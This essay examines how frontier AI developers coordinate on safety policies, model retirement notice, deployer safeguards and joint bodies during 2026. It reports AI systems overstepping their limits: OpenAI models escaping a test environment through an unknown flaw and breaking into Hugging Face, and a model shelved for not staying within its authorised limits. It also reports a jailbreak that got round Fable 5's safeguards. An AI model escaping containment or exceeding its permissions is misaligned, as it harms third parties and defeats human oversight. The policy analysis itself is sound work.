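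Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. This is weak evidence, because the article is AI-written and rests on the headline and opening of a Financial Times story. But whether a model has crossed this threshold matters to rivals, because Anthropic's promises about delaying for safety can apply once it concludes that one has. If Anthropic heavily redacts the public version of a risk report on such a model, it must also give outside reviewers a version with only the legally required redactions. Experts who had seen the evidence could not easily agree on whether the threshold had been crossed, so a competitor reading the policy from outside had little chance of predicting it.

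### Rules that depend on rivals

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have made their rules depend on what other developers do. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. Until April 2025, OpenAI had committed not to release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the policy as revised that month, OpenAI would release high-risk models with suitable safeguards and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

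Before OpenAI lowers its safeguards in response to a rival, the framework requires it to confirm that the rival has released such a system without comparable protection, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse and a second developer's stop 98%. A third developer then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. If the second developer had the same clause, both it and OpenAI could argue that misuse was already easy and lower their safeguards to any level above 50%. The clause prevents the two from undercutting each other, but the least careful developer's safeguards determine the minimum for both.

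Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Despite the exception added in 2024, the pledge applied largely regardless of what rivals did. Version 3.0 replaced it with a set of plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do, a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, and three commitments that depend on competitors:

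- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead**, it will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- **If every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument**, Anthropic will delay until it matches or exceeds their precautions.
- **If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost**, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

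The first two commitments leave a wide gap between them. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all close to building a highly capable model, and one rival is careful while the other is careless. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not every competitor has strong safeguards. Anthropic could still pause, and writes that it would strongly consider doing so, but the careful rival could not count on it. The second commitment is also hard to trigger, because even small doubts about each competitor add up.

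Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet. In its announcement, quoted in City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the company also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake.

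In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its promise. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it made it harder to build trust later, both between labs and between labs and governments. In a second post, he describes the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time.

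As written, Anthropic's old pledge was much easier to plan around, because a rival mostly needed to know whether Anthropic had adequate safeguards. Now a rival also has to guess how large Anthropic thinks its lead is and what it believes about other developers. But Anthropic withdrew the pledge before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, so a rival that had planned around an unconditional pause would have been wrong. An openly stated condition is more useful than a promise that the company would drop under pressure. Rivals can also see from the condition that convincing evidence of their own safety might earn restraint in return.

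In the two-lab games, Anthropic's second commitment would be close to the strategy of an assurance-game player who is careful if confident that the others will be. This makes labs' expectations of each other more important, because if several labs adopt such clauses and each doubts the others, all of them can take less care without breaking a rule. OpenAI's clause is somewhat easier to predict because everyone can see a rival's release, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can observe its belief about its lead.

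A predictable procedure could make up for some of this. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Outsiders therefore know who can change the policy but not when, because Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, and the policy doesn't limit the reasons for a change. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, several named executives can propose updates to it, and the company formally assesses it at least once a year. A yearly assessment gives rivals a rough idea of when to look for changes, but it doesn't stop OpenAI from making them in between.

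### What companies agree on and what they do

Disagreement about good practice does not explain much of this instability. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society about 50 possible safety practices. About 98% agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict how people use models, and hire people to attack the models to find flaws. The survey predates nearly all the frontier safety policies, so it shows early agreement, not current opinion. It also covered practices only in general terms, and labs that favour testing can still disagree about which result should stop a release.

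Conduct has been less consistent. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 signatories on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. A low score may mean that a company kept its security measures private, which can be sensible, rather than that it had none. But silence is nearly as unhelpful as a breach to a rival trying to tell whether others are keeping their commitments.

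The Seoul commitments had a clearer test, because signatories had to publish a policy by February 2025. METR's list of published policies includes ten of the original sixteen signatories. xAI met the deadline with a draft, then missed its own deadline for the final version. Publishing a policy is also easier than following it, and does not prove that a company does so.

Expert reviewers grade companies for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and in the December 2025 edition no company scored above C+ overall or above D for its plans to control AI that might threaten humanity's survival. The institute campaigns against racing to build such systems, and its grades measure how good a company's practices are, not whether the company kept to its own rules. The low grades suggest that even a company that fully complied with its current policies would leave much safety work undone.

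After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed one set of tests to provide the safety margin that the policy described. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval to six months, and it loosened the margin requirement because its tests could not measure a margin reliably. The original rules seem to have required more precision than anyone could deliver, though a sceptic could also see the changes as a company rewriting rules it had broken.

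More recently, Anthropic has set public goals with target dates and reported on them. One was to build an internal system that would be as good at finding ways round its safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to do so through its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed this in October 2026, almost three months early. The company had described such goals as targets, "not hard commitments", so in this case it did more than its rules required.

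### Restraint by single companies

Several developers held back releases in 2026, though no agreement required it. If rivals could have predicted these decisions from the developers' published rules, they could have planned around them.

In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an exchange in which Amodei later cited the delay as one of the company's costly acts of restraint. None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns cyberattacks, so nobody could have predicted the decision from the policy.

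OpenAI's pause on some Astra work in early August is the best example of restraint that could be predicted from a rule, since the company's framework required safeguards during the development of a Critical model. The next pause is less clearly an example. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring.

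OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to what a model can do, and has no rule requiring a two-week pause in training after a break-in. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, because its models were approaching thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Rivals could not tell how long the remaining restrictions would last. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that teams would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, as Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported. The new monitoring also had an overhead of about 20% of computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

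In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the decision to the model's failure to stay reliably within its authorised limits. A rival could have known that OpenAI would care about this, but the thresholds in OpenAI's published framework measure capability and don't specify how often a model must overstep its limits before OpenAI would cancel a launch.

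Anthropic's delay of its next model was the most deliberate of these decisions. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had moved pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities, from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had raised its safety and security requirements for training. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller experiments continued, which would recover some of the lost time, and that Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress on security was unsatisfactory.

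A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose nearly half its lead by pausing for six weeks while the rival kept going. Yet Anthropic's public policy gave no sign that the company would raise its standard in November, and it is unclear whether any of the commitments about competitors applied. The company had only reserved the right to pause whenever it saw fit.

These decisions are good evidence that a developer can hold back without first knowing what its rivals will do, but much weaker evidence that developers can hold back together. Anthropic announced its delay after the month in which training should have begun, so a rival willing to slow down at the same time could not prepare. The company's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research is more helpful for coordination, because competitors can read the rule before it applies.

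## What deployers can plan on

Developers' release decisions also affect firms that have no say in them. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on Claude has to plan around when Anthropic launches, changes and withdraws its models. Developers publish rules about this too, and they retire models often enough that anyone can check whether they follow the rules.

### Why a new model can undo old safeguards

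Deployers often add safeguards, such as filters that block harmful answers, and fit them to the model they use. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers per million and the deployer's filter catches 95% of them, so 5 reach users. A replacement model gives only 50 but words them differently, so the filter catches only 80% and 10 reach users. Although the new model is safer on its own, twice as many harmful answers reach users until the deployer adjusts the filter.

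Small technical changes can do similar damage. On September 17, 2026, Google released a new version of its Antigravity Agent, which writes and runs code, and renamed its file-creation tool from `write_file` to `write_to_file`. A deployer who monitored only for the old name would have missed every file the new version created. Google gave deployers 18 days before it shut down the old version.

Deployers and developers also need information from each other when something goes wrong. A deployer sees what happened to its own users, while the developer can check whether the same trick works on other customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company required customers of that model to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could study attempts to get round the safeguards.

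Information passes less reliably between a developer and a deployer that rents its model through a cloud company. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises to email its direct customers before it retires a model, but tells customers on cloud platforms to check the retirement dates themselves. An incident report that has to pass through a cloud company could also get lost.

### Notice periods and actual retirements

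OpenAI and Anthropic promise minimum notice periods. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest dates on which models might shut down, and Google promises notice before the actual date but doesn't specify how much.

| Developer | Current rule | Notice given in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for general models and three for specialised variants and image models; as little as two weeks for previews; less if safety or compliance requires it | Six months for GPT-5 and o3 (ending December 2026); three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (ending January 2027) |
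| Anthropic | At least 60 days, plus a tentative earliest date a year after launch | 60 to 62 days for six of the eight models it retired in 2026; 114 and 189 days for the others |
| Google | An earliest possible date, then an exact date with unspecified notice | 103 days for Gemini 2.0 Flash; 15 for three Veo video models; Gemini 3.7 Flash deprecated and replaced on the same day |

Anthropic kept to its current rule every time, but the rule used to be stricter. In 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice of retirement and at least a year of availability after launch. A deployer that chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet under those terms got 76 days' notice in August 2025.

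OpenAI has also changed its terms. In August 2026, its *Deprecations* had no shorter notice period for image models and promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety required a faster retirement. By November, OpenAI had introduced the three-month notice period for image models and dropped that promise. It then gave three months' notice for GPT Image 2, although a deployer reading the August rule would have expected at least six.

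The short notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is harder to explain, because neither looks like a preview or a specialised variant, and OpenAI lists no safety or compliance reason. One poster on OpenAI's developer forum complained in a thread title of a shutdown "without required notice". Unless OpenAI gives a reason, deployers cannot tell whether it broke its notice rule or used the exception to it.

Google has moved its model retirement dates in both directions. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a post on Google's developer forum, a deployer who expected Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro to be retired on June 17 pointed out that the likely replacements were still previews. Google later listed October 16 as the earliest date, and in September it promised to keep serving the 2.5 models until further notice. On December 1, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*,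 Google announced deprecations and automatic routing affecting the 2.5 models and Gemini 4 Argon, which had been generally available for only seven weeks.

Companies between the developer and the deployer set their own schedules for retiring models. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, previously promised at least six months' notice, but for models launched since September 7, 2026, its *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of either six months or 45 days, depending on the model. The data company Snowflake planned in its *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* to drop Claude Opus 4 from several of its services on May 1, about six weeks before Anthropic retired it. A deployer therefore has to plan around the earliest date set by any company it depends on.

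Developers set these notice rules without any agreement with their rivals. They seem to offer notice because customers want to know how long a model will last, which mildly supports the incentives-first answer. But the rules still differ between developers despite this demand, and it did not stop Anthropic from reducing its promised notice from six months to 60 days.

### Three unexpected restrictions

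Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, it received a government order to cut off access for every foreign national. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who was running a script that tried Fable 5 every minute or so, lost access at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived.

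The order gave no details of the security concern, so Anthropic had to work out which report had prompted it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identifies a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that got the model to identify software flaws. In Anthropic's tests, several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. This is Anthropic's own account of an order against its product, but it also reports that government testers judged the model's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

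Deployers could switch to Anthropic's older models, which the order didn't cover, or to another company's. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised developers and their customers to consider controls that check users' nationality. Such checks might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but nobody had an obvious reason to build them before June 12.

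Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter that, by Anthropic's figures, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flagged harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic sent blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A deployer that had tested Fable 5 in June therefore needed to test it again in July, even though the model's name was the same. McCann (2026) warned businesses in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* not to expect a simple return to normal.

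Cursor, a coding tool that offered its users OpenAI's models, had much more warning. On August 28, OpenAI proposed in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) to end Cursor's access on November 12. This gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the most its contract allowed, but OpenAI would not supply any future models in the meantime. The company doubted that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms of service because it believed Elon Musk's companies had broken them before.

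Cursor could have foreseen the risk, since its contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of owner. SpaceX had announced its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in June, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. Cursor's users were less able to foresee the risk because the contract was a custom agreement. They could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026).

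IDC, a market research firm, argues that the decision also turned access into a way to hurt competitors, because OpenAI sells a rival coding tool, Codex. SpaceX owns xAI, another frontier developer. OpenAI may sincerely have worried about misuse, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it acted on that concern or on its commercial interest. If developers can cut off rivals on broadly worded safety grounds, the rivals have less reason to trust them on safety.

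By contrast, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities from the start. It warned on August 7 that Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical level and began releasing the model on September 3, so deployers had 27 days to prepare for limits on its cyber features. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests.

Approved security teams can get more access through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two levels of access, Blue and Red, and recommends Blue for most defensive work. On November 5, OpenAI used the programme to release GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding flaws, reproducing them in authorised test environments and checking the fixes. The same day, it announced that an older cyber preview would close in February. The listed replacement is "the most capable cyber model available to you", so the model a deployer gets depends on what it has been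 approved to use.

Staged access is easier to plan around than a sudden suspension. A deployer that builds on the restricted version loses nothing when OpenAI widens access, whereas one that built on Fable 5 in its first three days lost access to the model. But a security firm waiting for approval still needs to know how to qualify and roughly how long the decision will take so it can tell its customers when a product will be ready.

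### How deployers protect themselves

Forum posts and practitioners' advice show some of the ways deployers respond, but not how many deployers respond in each way. One common precaution is pinning, which means requesting a specific model version instead of a label such as `gemini-flash-latest` that Google can point to a newer one. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* warns that forty-five days' notice "is not a quarter of planning" and advises readers to check the notice period before they pin.

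Pinning a model version failed on October 8, when Google began sending requests that specified Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for only eight weeks. Products kept working, so a deployer might not have noticed that its filters were now checking a different model's answers. Anthropic returns an error when a customer requests a retired model. An error is more disruptive but probably safer for a product that depends on careful testing, because the deployer has to choose the replacement.

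Keeping a second supplier ready would have helped with Fable 5, but only if the deployer had already adapted its safeguards to that supplier's model. Deployers can also lose access to a backup model by not using it. Once a model on AWS is due for retirement, existing customers may lose access after 15 days of inactivity, and Google has restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. Deployers may therefore need to send some real work to a backup model to keep access.

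Another option is to wait before adopting a new model. A deployer that always waited a month would have avoided the Fable 5 suspension entirely, but would have spent that month on an older model that might have weaker safeguards. Deployers can also stop using an old model too early. Anthropic had promised to keep Claude Haiku 4.5 until at least October 15, 2026, and had still not announced its retirement in early December. Given the 60-day rule, a deployer that stopped using it on October 15 did so at least three and a half months before it had to.

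These precautions also affect whether deployers could enforce a safety norm. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, customers deter bad conduct by boycotting the seller. If a developer skips an agreed test, a deployer with a tested backup model can switch within days, but one that needs six months to switch can hardly threaten to leave. Better notice rules make a backup easier to maintain because the deployer can schedule its testing, but they do not provide one.

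### When developers should act without notice

If a model turns out to be helping people attack power grids, a developer should not keep it running for 60 days just because it promised that much notice. It has to weigh the harm that notice allows against the disruption it prevents. Suppose that immediate withdrawal would cost deployers $30 million, that 60 days' notice would save them all of it, and that a week's notice would save them $20 million. If the hazard causes $2 million of expected harm a day, 60 days' notice allows $120 million of harm, far more than it saves. A week's notice allows $14 million, which is less than it saves, so it is better than no notice. At $5 million a day, even a week is too long, because it allows $35 million of harm to save $20 million.

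This calculation leaves out the risk that an announcement would prompt attackers to use the model while they still could, which favours acting faster. It also leaves out the harm from rushing to untested replacements, which favours acting more slowly. A developer may be able to avoid both problems by blocking the dangerous behaviour and leaving the rest of the model available, much as Anthropic eventually did with Fable 5. The government could reply that it had to act before anyone knew whether the jailbreak was narrow, but that reason weakens once tests are complete.

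Developers can keep stable notice rules and still withdraw a model in an emergency. For routine retirements, deployers need predictable terms, such as a fixed minimum notice period that covers every model launched while it is in force. Nobody can predict the date of an emergency, so for emergency withdrawals deployers need a predictable procedure. They should know who can withdraw a model and on what grounds, how soon they will learn the reason, and what has to happen before the model returns.

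OpenAI's exception for "safety or compliance concerns" mostly falls short of this standard. OpenAI does not define the concerns or promise to explain them, and AWS has adopted the same exception for its customers who use GPT-6.1 Sol. If OpenAI can invoke the exception without saying so, deployers will reasonably plan for less than six months' notice.

Anthropic has proposed clearer grounds in the form of a severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Developers would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic would start deploying countermeasures against the most severe class as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Deployers cannot yet tell from the scale which scores would lead to a full withdrawal,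 and the scale does not bind the government.

A common scale could also make developers more willing to withdraw a dangerous model. A developer that withdraws one alone loses customers to rivals, whose models may have the same problem. During the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic's customers could have switched to GPT-5.5, which could identify the same software flaws without a jailbreak. If every developer had to apply the same test to its own models, the first to report a problem would risk losing less business.

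## What developers have done together, and what came first

Joint efforts since 2023 offer some evidence on whether rival developers can exercise restraint together. In each case, it matters which rules the companies could foresee, what they agreed to, what rule followed, and who could check that they complied.

### Shared information and swapped tests

The first joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, followed a promise to the US government. On July 21, 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to join or establish forums that would develop shared standards and exchange information about risks, according to CMSWire's *Biden Bags Big Seven*. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

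A rival could have foreseen that some forum would exist, but not what its members would tell each other. Members did not sign an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities until March 2025. The Forum has also published voluntary guidance on testing and safety frameworks. Outsiders cannot see what members share, so they cannot tell whether a company reports a dangerous finding promptly or withholds it.

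None of the four founders had published a frontier safety policy when they set up the Forum. They evidently did not need predictable release rules to start talking, although the White House pledge probably encouraged them.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. Each company relaxed some external safeguards so that they would not interfere with the tests. Both published their results on August 27, under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for false statements, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse.

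Neither company's release rules were stable at the time. OpenAI had replaced its framework in April, and Anthropic had narrowed a security standard in May. The exercise is therefore the clearest counterexample to the claim that developers need predictable deployment norms before they can test each other's models. But the companies risked little by taking part. The models were already on sale, so a bad result could not delay a launch, and the companies had not agreed on a score that a model had to reach.

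The arrangement also continued despite a dispute. On August 1, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. Rivals can apparently maintain a narrow safety arrangement during a business dispute.

### A letter about missing tools

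On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The order gave American developers a federal procedure to plan around, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it. But developers had reason to doubt it would last, because Trump had revoked the previous administration's AI order only 17 months earlier.

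The employees' petition about slowing down, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text and reports 1,224 signatories. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down if it ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

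The signatories included people who could influence company decisions. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

Their comments on the statement's website show that they had settled little. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in, although the statement was addressed to the government.

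People who disagreed about what the rule should be could therefore still agree that they might need one. The statement created no obligations, so there was no compliance to check. It may have made each company somewhat more confident that senior people at its rivals would favour restraint. That confidence could matter in the assurance game, although a chief scientist's signature does not commit the company's board.

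### An offer that a rival matched

Lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws then asked for a firmer commitment. In a September 4 letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they called on the labs to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, arguing that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* eight days later. His plan had three parts, and Anthropic committed to the first on its own. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), he promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match it, according to the news agency ANI.

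Developers had no shared norm on embedded evaluators when Anthropic offered to host them and OpenAI matched the offer. Anthropic could go first probably because it had little to lose. If OpenAI had refused, Anthropic would have paid to host evaluators and risked some leaks, but it could have kept developing at the same speed. The second part of the plan was for companies to coordinate on pace. A company that slowed down first would fall behind if nobody followed, so the success with evaluators is only weak evidence that the same approach would work for pace.

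Outside assessors had already begun to show what they could do with access. On August 26, METR published an investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack. METR's November review of Anthropic's internal data gave rivals an estimate of how fast Anthropic's capabilities were growing. Both reports were public, so they could shorten the observation lag.

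However, two published reports do not establish a permanent presence. A rival cannot rely on embedded evaluators until it knows how often they will report and whether the host company can block their reports. If it can, the absence of a report might mean that the evaluators found nothing or that the company blocked publication.

### A standards body that is still a plan

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test frontier models before release. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the AI companies would pay for the body, the US government would back it, and independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, models would later have to pass them to be deployed in the US.

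The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day. Amodei agreed with its direction but had argued for a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. The leaders disagreed mainly about who should hold the authority, so they found it harder to agree on procedure than on testing in general.

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies had first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies then planned to go ahead without the government.

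Some headlines overstate the companies' progress. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), The Information's original report on the revised plan, describes a body that the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Hassabis had wanted it running before the end of the year. The companies had approached possible chief executives and were still considering whether the body should test models itself.

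The proposed authority, patterned on the organisation that regulates US brokers, would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are still unspecified. ETV Bharat also reports that it would turn the three companies' existing public commitments into practical benchmarks.

If that is right, the companies first wrote their separate rules, then coordinated on how to measure them, and would agree on a common norm last. The published policies gave the companies something to compare, which supports the weaker claim that norms are helpful. But the companies were still rewriting those policies while they planned the body, so this does not support the claim that the norms had to be stable.

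### Auditors before standards

The White House Accord went from plan to signature faster. Trump signed it on September 29 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, each company would set up strong internal controls, work with an independent external auditor, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

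Rivals could have foreseen some of these measures, because companies were already taking them or had promised to. The text was less specific about what the measures should achieve, so two companies could both comply while watching for different dangers. According to ynet's *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ*, it required internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and how well the models kept to set goals and principles.

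The signatories set dates 65 days later, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3. CNA (2026) gives the schedule:

- **By December 31, 2026**, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting the controls in place.
- **By January 31, 2027**, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

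An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards are due, and a board committee could review compliance on the day they take effect. An auditor who starts early can help write standards that are possible to audit. But when companies agreed on the dates and on who would check them, they had only the beginnings of a predictable procedure and did not yet know exactly what the checkers would look for.

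The Accord requires little coordination. Each company has its own controls, auditor and committee, and the December schedule does not require auditors to inform rivals. This may explain why sceptics of joint action could sign. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat. In September, Nvidia's Jensen Huang made a similar argument against a coordinated pause.

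Earlier promises to a president give some reason to doubt how long the Accord will last. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 companies for *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* whether they would keep the commitments they had made to Biden. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Companies that did not confirm their commitments may still have kept them, and Google and Salesforce had published progress updates, but a rival could not have safely relied on a promise that its maker would no longer confirm. The Accord itself suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", which would make them less dependent on one administration.

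### Paris and Dumfries

On November 9, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models and agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats in a shared public repository. Developers also promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to establish ways of shutting those systems down.

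The signatories treated predictability as something cooperation should produce. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reports that they stressed the need for a clear and predictable regulatory framework. Governments also committed to clarifying who is responsible for large-scale harm, partly to give companies legal certainty. This suggests that companies value predictable rules but will sign a joint declaration without them. The declaration was easy to sign, however, because it has no sanctions or binding deadlines. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global para la regulación* adds that it leaves the checking largely to developers for now.

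The Dumfries House Principles, published on December 4, require even less. King Charles brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September, and confidential discussions afterward produced the text, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). The companies helped draft the ten principles, but none formally signed them, and the document requires no reporting, as Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) points out.

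One part of the document might eventually become a real constraint. It calls for international agreement on red lines around biological weapons, self-replicating AI, and attacks on critical systems. Red lines are closer to all-or-nothing rules than a promise to be careful is, so by Schelling's reasoning they should make better focal points. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants G20 leaders to ratify a global AI agreement in November 2027. But developers cannot tell exactly where the red lines are until governments define them.

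### Did the Hugging Face break-in do the work?

Perhaps the companies came together because they were frightened, and norms had little to do with it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. According to The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's account, the models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their test environment, reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, which they had inferred might host solutions to the benchmark.

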